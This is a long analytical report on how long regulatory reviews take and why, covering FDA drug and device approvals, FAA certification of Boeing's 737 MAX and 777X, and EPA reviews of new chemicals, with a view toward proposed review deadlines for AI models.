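*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) provides the best-known evidence of harm from review deadlines. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times since 1993. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very uncertain, and the true odds of withdrawal could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8 times as high.

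The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. A senior FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline, which would make the drugs in the comparison group the unusual ones.

KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but replied that the FDA's own records had left out "a whole bunch" of them. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

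Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had been put in the wrong group, the corrected rates would be about 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is why the two sides argued so hard over individual drugs, and why neither version of the data settles the question.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had worse safety records. Data from the FDA's expert committees suggested that this was because officials short of time cut back on the last stage of the work, when they settle the label warnings and plan how to manage risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed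 this paper too, writing that it contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. They reran the analysis after correcting both problems.

Difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with worrying side effects is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches, and more likely to cause safety problems later, even if nobody rushes the review. The deadline would then appear to cause problems that came from the drug itself.

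In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) partly avoid this problem by looking at approval dates instead. Regulators approve more drugs at the end of the month, before national holidays and above all in December, even where no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues' 2021 summary reports that 18.64% of approvals across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the 8.3% expected from an even spread. These drugs led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than others did.

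A drug's chemistry doesn't depend on the time of year, so this pattern is harder to attribute to difficult cases. Companies might time their weaker applications to finish before the end of the year, or regulators might leave awkward decisions until last. But similar patterns around several kinds of deadline, in several countries, make it fairly likely that haste at the end of a review does some harm.

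Studies of average speed are more reassuring. The US Government Accountability Office (2002) found that companies had withdrawn 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before user fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after, a difference that means very little because withdrawals are so rare. *How safe are new drugs* found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn in Canada did not change between 1990 and 2009. On side effects, Olson (2008) linked faster reviews to a greater number of serious side effects, while Grabowski and Wang (2008) found no link.

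These results can be reconciled. If the FDA hires more reviewers and finishes in ten months what used to take thirty, it may do the same amount of work on each drug. If it is behind schedule with two weeks left before a deadline, it has to skip some of that work. User fees brought both the extra staff and the deadlines, so comparing drug withdrawals before and after the fees mixes the two effects.

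### Review capacity or evidence?

More staff and firmer deadlines have already removed most of the review delay they could. The average review took 33 months in 1991, and the median review of a new drug took 11.7 months in 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but reviews are probably well over a year shorter than they were.

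Yet drugs did not reach the market much sooner after their first human trials. Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009) reports that the average approval time had fallen to 1.1 years by 2005–07, but trials and review together still took about eight years. Trials had become longer, which offset the time the FDA had saved.

Speeding up review further would save only a limited amount of time. If the FDA decided on every standard application in two months instead of twelve, the typical drug would arrive ten months sooner, a saving of 10% on a median of 8.3 years. Cutting the review of a priority drug from eight months to two would save six months. Both figures assume that the company could start selling immediately and that the agency could find enough reviewers to treat every drug as an emergency.

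Changing the evidence required can save much more time. Under the accelerated approval programme, companies can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. Brown and colleagues estimate that this shortens development by three years, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5. In Wong and colleagues' data, the median time in trials was 4.9 years for these drugs and 7.2 for those in no expedited programme. Part of the difference is due to the kind of drug that qualifies, since cancer trials can often show an effect quickly. As a result of accelerated approval, patients take some drugs for years before anyone knows whether the drugs help.

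Better advice can also shorten trials without lowering the standard. The FDA's "breakthrough" programme gives promising drugs more attention from senior staff while trials are still under way. Chandra and colleagues, whose research ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) draws on, found that the programme cut late-stage development time by about 23%, with no sign of more safety problems. If late-stage trials take three years, that saves about eight months, nearly as much as shortening the review to two months would. The extra staff time is also a form of review capacity, but the FDA uses it years before formal review begins.

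For a typical new drug today, a shortage of review capacity can account for at most about ten months of the eight to ten years between the first human trial and approval. Producing the evidence takes nearly all the rest. It is harder to tell how much of that time is due to the law, because doctors and insurers would want some trials even if the FDA did not. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated that the 1962 law doubled the cost of a new drug, which suggests that the law's share is substantial, but their estimate is nearly 50 years old and measures cost rather than time.

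## Who waits longest for medical device approval?

The FDA also reviews medical devices, from contact lenses to pacemakers, and how long a company waits depends heavily on how new its device is. A decision takes under five months on average for a device that resembles one already on sale, and more than ten for a new high-risk device. Historically, the first company to bring a kind of high-risk device to the FDA has waited several months longer than the companies that followed it.

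### Risk classes and routes to market

Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk (Rogers 2025, *Regulating the Innovators*). Makers of Class I devices, such as ventilator tubing, generally only have to register their factories. Most Class II devices, such as soft contact lenses, go through a process called 510(k), in which the FDA clears a device once the company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Class III devices, such as coronary stents, generally need full premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

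A new kind of device has no existing device to be equivalent to, so it starts in Class III even if it poses little risk. Since 1997, makers of such devices have been able to ask the FDA for a lower class through a third route, called De Novo.

The 510(k) is by far the most used route. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions, compared with 69 De Novo requests and 90 applications for premarket approval (PMA) or for major changes to approved devices, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. In a 2010 survey that Rogers cites, companies put the average cost of dealing with the FDA at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for a PMA. Most of the 204 companies were young firms estimating their own costs, so these figures may be high.

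### Deadlines and actual times

By law, a company must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a Class II device, and it can't start selling until the FDA clears the device, even if that takes more than 90 days. The legal deadlines are 120 days for a De Novo request and 180 days for a PMA. As with drugs, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to performance goals in return.

Those goals count only "FDA days", the days when the application is with the agency. Reviewers aim to tell the company about any serious problems by day 60 of a 510(k) or day 90 of a PMA. If they formally ask for more information, the clock stops until the company answers. The table gives average times for applications from fiscal year 2024. It uses the FDA's figures to June 2026 and, for De Novo requests, the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). Few PMAs go to a panel of outside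 experts, so the row for those PMAs combines six decisions from 2023 and 2024.

| Route | Legal deadline | FDA's goal, in FDA days | Days with the FDA | Days with the company | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 | 95% within 90 | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| De Novo | 120 | 70% within 150 | 121 | 126 | 248 |
| PMA without a panel | 180 | 90% within 180 | 171 | 149 | 320 |
| PMA with a panel | 180 | 90% within 320 | 307 | 133 | 440 |

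(The De Novo figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Nearly half of the total time on the first three routes is time with the company, when the FDA's clock is stopped. This time also explains most of the difference between quick and slow 510(k)s. A fifth of 510(k)s spent no time with the company, while another fifth spent at least 157 days. Time with the FDA varied much less, and the agency usually finished close to its limit. For PMAs without a panel, about three-fifths of decisions came between day 175 and day 180.

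The FDA is partly responsible for the stopped time, because it decides what to ask companies for. The FDA and companies therefore share a second set of goals for average total time, which the FDA has found harder to meet. It decided 99% of the 510(k)s from 2024 within 90 FDA days, but their average total time, as measured for the shared goal, was 139 days, 15 days over the target. PMAs from 2023 averaged 302 days against a target of 290. The 510(k) target fell to 112 days for 2025, and applications from that year were averaging 141 days by June 2026, with 98 still undecided.

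The current agreement ends on 30 September 2027, according to the FDA (2026). MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the draft of the next agreement would raise the 510(k) target back to 128 days in 2028 and return it to 112 by 2032. The PMA target would stay at 285 days.

Analysts at the investment bank BTIG found longer waits. PMAs approved in the first half of 2026 had taken 599 days on average, up from 402 in 2025, according to MedTech Dive. A few extreme cases among the 23 approvals raised the 2026 average. BTIG measured the time to approval, whereas the FDA's 320-day average measures the time to a formal decision, which can be a refusal. Of the 63 decisions behind the FDA's average, eight were "not approvable" and six were withdrawals by the company or deletions by the FDA. A company that eventually wins approval after a refusal waits much longer than 320 days.

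### The first device of a new kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared approval times for the first high-risk device in a category with times for the devices that followed. The study used 30 years of FDA data, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The comparison was possible because the FDA gives each narrow type of device its own product code. The first device spent 7.2 months longer in the approval process, or 34% more, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for a later one.

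Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that early movers had a regulatory advantage. For devices, Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the extra wait added about $6.7 million to the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The wait also used up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Small companies seem to avoid going first. Private firms with revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of new kinds of devices.

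Stern considered two explanations for why reviewers might need longer. They might not yet understand a new technology, or they might understand it well enough but not know, any more than the company does, what evidence the application should contain. Stern's example of the second problem, quoted in MedWrench's *Two eminent reasons to speed device approvals*, is drug-eluting stents, small mesh tubes that hold an artery open and slowly release a drug. A company first applied to sell one in 2002, but the FDA did not publish draft guidance on how to test them until 2008.

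The evidence favours the second explanation. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. However, the FDA chooses when to write guidelines, and it may do so after several applications have taught its reviewers what to look for. In that case, some of the later speed comes from their experience rather than the guidelines. Either way, the pioneer bears the burden of working out the test, and its competitors benefit from the result.

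Stern's data predate the current goals, but new kinds of device still wait longer. In the table, a De Novo request takes 104 days longer than a 510(k). The FDA accounts for 46 of those days and the company for 57. De Novo requests also fail much more often. The FDA granted 29 of the 72 from 2024, while it cleared over 95% of the 510(k)s on which it reached a decision. This comparison is rougher than Stern's because the two routes handle different devices, and a new kind of device may warrant a longer review.

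### Stents in Europe and the United States

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, asked whether a longer wait can be worth it. They studied coronary stents in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certified that a stent was safe. In the United States, the FDA also required proof that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

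European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but they made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

American doctors had much better evidence. Companies had published a clinical trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with 1,313 patients on average. For stents available only in Europe, the figures were 20% and 280 patients. Recruiting the extra patients added about nine months to the trials, nearly as long as the gap between the European and American launches. So the American delay, like most of the delay in drug development, probably came much more from producing the evidence than from reviewing it.

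To find out whether doctors valued that evidence, Grennan and Town looked at stents that were already on sale in Europe but still in American trials. If doctors were learning from the trials, European hospitals' use of these stents should have become steadier. It did, and average use also rose. Neither change occurred for stents that were not in American trials, even though uncertainty about quality was initially similar for both groups. Doctors seem to have learned very little from ordinary use, probably because nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

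Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to weigh better information against later access and higher costs. Its estimates suggest that:

- Europe could have gained 3–7% in total value to patients and companies by requiring more testing.
- The best policy was to run trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best policy.
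- Europe was benefiting from American trials. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4%.
- Monitoring after launch could raise total value by 15–18%, but only in the extreme case where it was as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra.

This is a strong argument against treating every month of delay as a loss, but it concerns only one product. Stents had good alternatives, so patients who waited for a new one still got treatment. In the model, the best trial length increases with the quality of existing treatments. Cardiologists also follow trial results closely. Since both regions required evidence of safety, the comparison can't show what would happen without that requirement.

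The ten-month gap may also be out of date, because Europe adopted stricter device rules in 2017 and manufacturers have complained about delays since. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that these delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts until 2026, when researchers produced an economic model of the effect. In the model, a longer assessment uses up more of a device's patent term. An extra three years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort by about 13%, though this estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

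### What happened when the FDA lowered the risk class

Review times leave out the devices that companies never develop because approval would cost too much. Rogers estimated this effect by comparing device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not moved or moved only later. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
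|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions up 140–315% | Modest rise in patent filings |
| Companies new to devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of outpatient procedures using the device | | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | Small rise that could be chance | Significant fall |

The largest increases in innovation came from small firms with little experience of the FDA. More surprisingly, safety also improved, which Rogers attributes partly to lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by saying they had followed the FDA's rules, and they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which can't escape damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices after the defence had disappeared, safety did not change.

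These results apply to established products that the FDA already had reason to consider fairly safe. Rogers warns that lowering a device's class early, while people are still discovering how it can fail, may increase risk. But the FDA can be very slow to act on good evidence. It took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to Class II, in 1994, and Powell (2018) argues that reclassification is slow and unpredictable in the same way critics say device review is generally. Until the change, every new lens of that type had to go through the more demanding process, and the FDA's averages don't include that delay.

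### Changes to a device already on sale

A company that changes a cleared device must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company needs a new 510(k). If not, the company records its reasoning in its own files and can sell the new version immediately.

The rules for Class III devices are stricter. A significant change to the design or software needs a supplement, which the FDA aims to decide within 180 FDA days, though some minor changes qualify for a 90-day supplement. For certain manufacturing changes, the company can go ahead after giving 30 days' notice unless the FDA objects. In 2025 the FDA authorised 2,210 supplements and 41 original PMAs, or about 54 supplements for every new approval, according to Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities*.

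This system is a poor fit for machine-learning software, because its makers may want to retrain it several times a year. Suppose a company has a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The company updates the program every three months, and each update needs a new 510(k). If each review took the average of 141 days, one update would still be under review when the next was ready, and the company would have about one and a half updates waiting on average.

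In 2022 Congress gave companies an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews the two together. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for three things:

1. A list of the specific changes the company intends to make, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of machine.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the data the company will use and the score the new version must reach.
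3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the company will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release an update that follows it without a new submission. If the stroke program's plan requires it to catch at least 95% of strokes on a fixed set of test scans, the company can release a retrained version that catches 96% as soon as it passes the plan's other tests, but can't release one that catches 93%. The ordinary rules apply to changes outside the plan, such as using the program to look for tumours.

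The plan moves review work from each update to the start, so the first review may take longer, but the updates then avoid both the FDA's queue and the periods when its review clock is stopped. Many devices could use such a plan. Emergo by UL reports that the FDA has authorised over 1,300 AI-enabled devices, though that total doesn't separate devices with a plan from those without. The approach depends on a company knowing in advance what it will change and how to test it, which is easier for a program with one medical task than for a general-purpose AI model.

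## How long does aircraft certification take?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, which normally takes three to nine years. The delay due to certification is much shorter, because the manufacturer is still designing, building and testing the aircraft for most of that time. Unlike drug and device companies, which usually bring the regulator a finished product, aircraft makers apply years before theirs is finished, often before they have settled the design. But Boeing's latest airliners have taken far longer to certify than their predecessors, and the regulator is only partly responsible.

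### From application to certificate

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, starting with a briefing on the planned aircraft. The main steps are:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies.
2. The two sides agree on which rules apply. These are normally the rules in force on the day of the application, plus special conditions for any feature the rules didn't anticipate.
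3. The manufacturer plans how it will show that the aircraft meets each rule. For example, it might calculate the strength of a wing and then bend a real one in a test rig. The two sides also settle which checks the FAA will do itself.
4. The manufacturer tests the parts on the ground and then flies the aircraft. Once the FAA considers the design safe and mature enough, it authorises official test flights, in which its own pilots can take part.
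5. The FAA reviews the results and the safety analyses, and issues the certificate.

A separate production certificate allows the company to build the design. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

An application to certify an airliner is valid for five years, according to Chan Robles' *14 C.F.R. Subpart B*. The FAA can allow longer if the manufacturer shows that it needs more time for "design, development, and testing", which implies that much of this work comes after the application. The time limit also stops a company from applying very early to lock in old rules, because a project that overruns may have to meet newer ones.

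### New types and amended types

A manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the aircraft's certificate instead of issuing a new one. The approval covers the change and its effect on the original design, according to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate*. Unchanged parts can often keep meeting the older rules. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and has handled every later version as an amendment.

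The FAA says that amending an aircraft's type certificate typically takes three to five years, and certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine. The midpoints differ by three years, but not all of that is due to lighter review, because a company that reuses an old fuselage also has less to design and test.

Boeing had another reason to keep its 737 MAX similar to earlier 737s. Airlines would save money if pilots could switch to the new aircraft without training in a flight simulator. This gave Boeing an incentive to present any new feature as a small change.

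### The schedule of the 737 MAX 8

The MAX 8 was the first version of the 737 MAX, and its certification followed this schedule:

| Step | Date | Months since application |
|---|---|---|
| Application | January 2012 | 0 |
| First flight | January 2016 | 48 |
| Certificate | March 2017 | 62 |
| First delivery | May 2017 | 64 |

The FAA writes that it spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX, but for the first four, Boeing had no MAX to fly or sell. Even with no regulator, Boeing would have flown the new model for many months before selling it. If it would have done nine months of test flights anyway, for instance, certification added about five of the 14 months between first flight and certificate. In the earlier formula, the elapsed review time R was long, but the preparation time P was nearly as long.

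Boeing's MAX 10, a longer version of the same aircraft, gives a better idea of the wait after test flights end. On 28 July 2026, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) announced that the aircraft had made its last planned certification flight, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 hours in the air. The FAA issued the certificate 12 weeks later, but not all of that time was spent waiting for the FAA, as Airways reported that Boeing still had documents and safety analyses to finish.

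Certification can also add time earlier, which is harder to see. The rules may require tests that the manufacturer would have skipped, or a design change halfway through. The manufacturer also can't start its official test flights until the FAA authorises them, so a slow decision can hold up the whole programme.

### What the FAA left to Boeing

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. The office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The agency therefore delegates many checks to a unit of Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf.

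The FAA argues that delegation increases the expertise available. It says that it has relied on delegation since the 1920s and that Europe has similar arrangements. It denies that it lets companies certify themselves, saying its own staff stay involved in testing anything new. Congress has repeatedly told the agency to delegate more to speed up certification.

On the 737 MAX, the checks left to Boeing eventually included the safety assessment of new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS automatically moved the tail to bring the nose down, making the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s.

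In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed two signals to activate, one from a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air and another showing a high g-force. In 2016, after test flights had begun, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down, and do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, although their manuals didn't mention the system.

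An investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing failed to submit certification documents to the FAA about these changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told investigators they did not. FAA pilots had also flown with MCAS during certification.

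### The crashes, the grounding and the 2020 law

A Lion Air MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed in March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. Flight Safety Foundation's *DOT Orders Audit of Boeing 737 MAX 8 Certification* (2019) reports that the transportation secretary ordered an audit the following week. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Al Jazeera's *US transport department faults aviation body over Boeing 737 MAX*. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to override it.

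The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, puts only part of the blame on delegation. As AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* quotes it, the FAA's guidance did "not adequately address integrating new technologies into existing aircraft models", and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. But the report found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes. If so, those processes allowed a major change to a safety system to go ahead without the engineers who most needed to know about it being told.

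Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots are likely to react, and it limited what the FAA could delegate on critical new features. It also set up a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA in February 2024.

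The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. The agency says it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. It has since allowed Boeing to resume, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's general authorisation for three years.

### Did delegation save more time than it cost?

The grounding took nearly 400 aircraft out of service worldwide and stopped deliveries of new ones. Nobody knows how much time delegation had saved, because nobody can observe how long the FAA would have taken to do the same work itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the FAA would have needed six more months and would have caught the fault. Delegation then saved six months on this aircraft but led to a loss of 20 months.

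Delegation also saves time on programmes that never end in a grounding. If it saves six months on each, just over three successful programmes would make up for one 20-month grounding, so delegation would save time overall unless it caused a disaster on more than about one programme in three. This calculation leaves out the 346 deaths, which are a much stronger argument against repeating the mistake than the lost flying time.

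We can't infer from the 737 MAX how often delegation leads to disaster. People studied it closely because it crashed, but the FAA has also delegated some of the checks on many aircraft that haven't crashed. A fair test would compare similar aircraft with more and less delegation, which is difficult because nearly every modern airliner has had some delegation.

It is also uncertain whether the FAA would have caught the fault. A larger team might have connected what its test pilots knew with what its engineers were assessing. But after the first crash, when the FAA understood MCAS much better, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. So the FAA could misjudge how urgent a danger was even when its own analysts assessed it.

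### Why later Boeing airliners have taken so long

Certification was much quicker before the crashes than after them:

| Aircraft | First flight | Certificate | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 14 months |
| 737 MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8 years 4 months |
| 777-9, the first 777X | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | 6 years 10 months so far |
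| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

According to a caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), the MAX 7 first flew on 16 March 2018, so the grounding can explain at most 20 months of its wait. The grounding can't directly explain any of the MAX 10's wait, because that aircraft first flew seven months after the grounding ended. Goytia (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 for Commercial Flight* that Boeing blamed the pandemic and new certification processes.

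The FAA did more of the work itself. In its statement on the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) writes that it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and other critical areas. It also required more tests and analysis where it thought them necessary. Congress wanted some of this when it passed the 2020 law, so some of the extra time resulted from a deliberate choice.

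The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Neither MAX was ready by then, so Congress exempted both on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements and has a better system for detecting false sensor readings. Existing MAX aircraft must get the upgrades by October 2029, so airlines can fly them for three years without features that the MAX 10 needed for approval.

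#### Design faults

The FAA also made Boeing redesign the MAX 7's engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption so it could deliver the aircraft before fixing the fault, but withdrew the request in January 2024. The FAA certified the aircraft 30 months later.

Boeing created this fault, but the regulator also contributed to the wait. The exemption request shows that Boeing was willing to sell the aircraft with the fault, as it already did with other MAX models, whose pilots were told to limit their use of the system. Without a certification rule, the MAX 7 would probably have reached airlines sooner, with a known defect. The rule therefore delayed the aircraft, but it also got the fault fixed.

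#### Production problems

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA had approved the design years earlier, and a design review cannot catch bolts that a factory later leaves out. The FAA then limited Boeing's production and put more inspectors in its factories. American Machinist's *FAA Expects Certification for Next 737 MAX Jets* (2026) lists this supervision among the reasons for the delay to the MAX 7 and 10.

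Production limits mostly affect how fast airlines get aircraft that are already approved. Boeing's output has since recovered, and in July 2026 the company was increasing 737 production to 47 a month. At that time, Boeing (2026) expected the MAX 7 and 10 to be certified in 2026, with first deliveries of each in 2027. On that schedule, the first MAX 7 will reach an airline at least five months after certification, compared with two months for the MAX 8.

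#### Is the FAA holding up the 777X?

Boeing originally planned to deliver its large new 777X in 2020. In October 2025, it moved the first delivery from 2026 to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025) reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the certification process and said that the company had found no new technical problems. AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* reports more specifically that the FAA had been slow to authorise test flights.

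That is the clearest case of a delay on the regulator's side, though Ortberg had an obvious reason to describe it that way. The FAA divides the official flight tests into stages, and Boeing can't start a stage without permission, so the review no longer runs fully alongside development. The FAA authorised the first stage in July 2024, four and a half years after the first flight, and stage 4B in the second quarter of 2026.

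A slow authorisation can also mean that the aircraft isn't ready. In 2021, the FAA refused to let official testing begin, partly because the aircraft had pitched without a pilot command during a test flight. In August 2024, Boeing stopped test flights for about five months after it found cracks in parts that hold the engines to the wings, a delay that faster FAA paperwork would not have prevented.

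The latest problem is a seal in the engine. GE Aerospace, which makes the engine, disclosed in February 2026 that the seal might wear out too soon. GE redesigned it and began shipping engines with the new version in the third quarter, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. Boeing can keep using the old seal for certification tests, but the new one needs separate FAA approval, which GE expected within a few months. In September, GE's finance chief was confident that the seal problem would not delay the aircraft's entry into service. That same month, Ortberg announced further delays because the engine still needed an approval, according to the German site airliners.de's *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. The FAA certified the original engine in 2020, so the missing approval was probably for the new seal.

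Lufthansa now expects its first 777-9 in the second quarter of 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27*. Emirates doesn't expect its first until the end of that year, according to airliners.de's *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787*. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported in November that certification was heading for another delay. Faster permission for test flights would have led to earlier certification, but the airlines might still have had to wait for the new seal.

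## Do review deadlines of 30 to 90 days hold?

Medicines and airliners take far longer to review than anyone has proposed for AI models. Three other American reviews have legal deadlines much closer to the AI proposals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has 90 days to review a new chemical, the Commerce Department has 30 days to object to exports of certain encryption products, and the antitrust agencies have 30 days to look at a large merger. A fourth review, of encryption software the government uses, has no legal deadline.

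The 30-day periods for exports and mergers usually seem to hold, while EPA usually misses its 90-day deadline for chemicals. One difference is that export and merger applicants may go ahead if the government hasn't objected by the deadline, while a chemical company has to keep waiting.

### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify EPA before making or importing a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start 90 days after giving notice unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices. It dropped the other 80% from further review, and those chemicals could go on sale.

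In June 2016 Congress reversed the default. EPA now has to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical, and the company can't start production until it does. The 90-day period stayed the same, but by EPA's estimate the work grew about fivefold. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), an audit for Congress, shows how long the reviews then took:

| Year EPA finished the review | 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | 181 days or more |
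|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, from 22 June | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to 16 May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The 2016 row makes EPA look better than it was because it covers only the first six months of the new law, too short a time for many long reviews to finish. The later rows are biased in both directions. EPA looks worse in years when it clears many old cases, but it also looks better than it should because the figures leave out unfinished reviews. In May 2022, it was still working on 10% of the notices it had received in 2018.

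EPA disputes that it missed these deadlines. A company may voluntarily suspend the 90-day period, so EPA can count a review as on time even if it ends many months after the 90 days have passed. EPA told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost every late case. It found only 22 exceptions in six years, which it attributed to data-entry errors. Companies have little reason to refuse a suspension, because they can't sell the chemical without a finding. If they refuse, EPA can find that it has too little information, which leads to restrictions or more tests.

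#### Why the reviews run late

EPA mainly blames a shortage of staff. The office that handles both new and existing chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in fiscal year 2022 and thought it needed 374. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had just two human health assessors, the specialists who judge whether a chemical could make people ill. EPA planned to increase this to about 11, but training new assessors takes months and leaves senior colleagues less time for their own reviews.

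Companies also cause some of the delay. When a company sends missing information late, EPA often has to redo its risk assessment. The agency looked at 94 such cases and found that it had sometimes reworked the same review several times, adding months.

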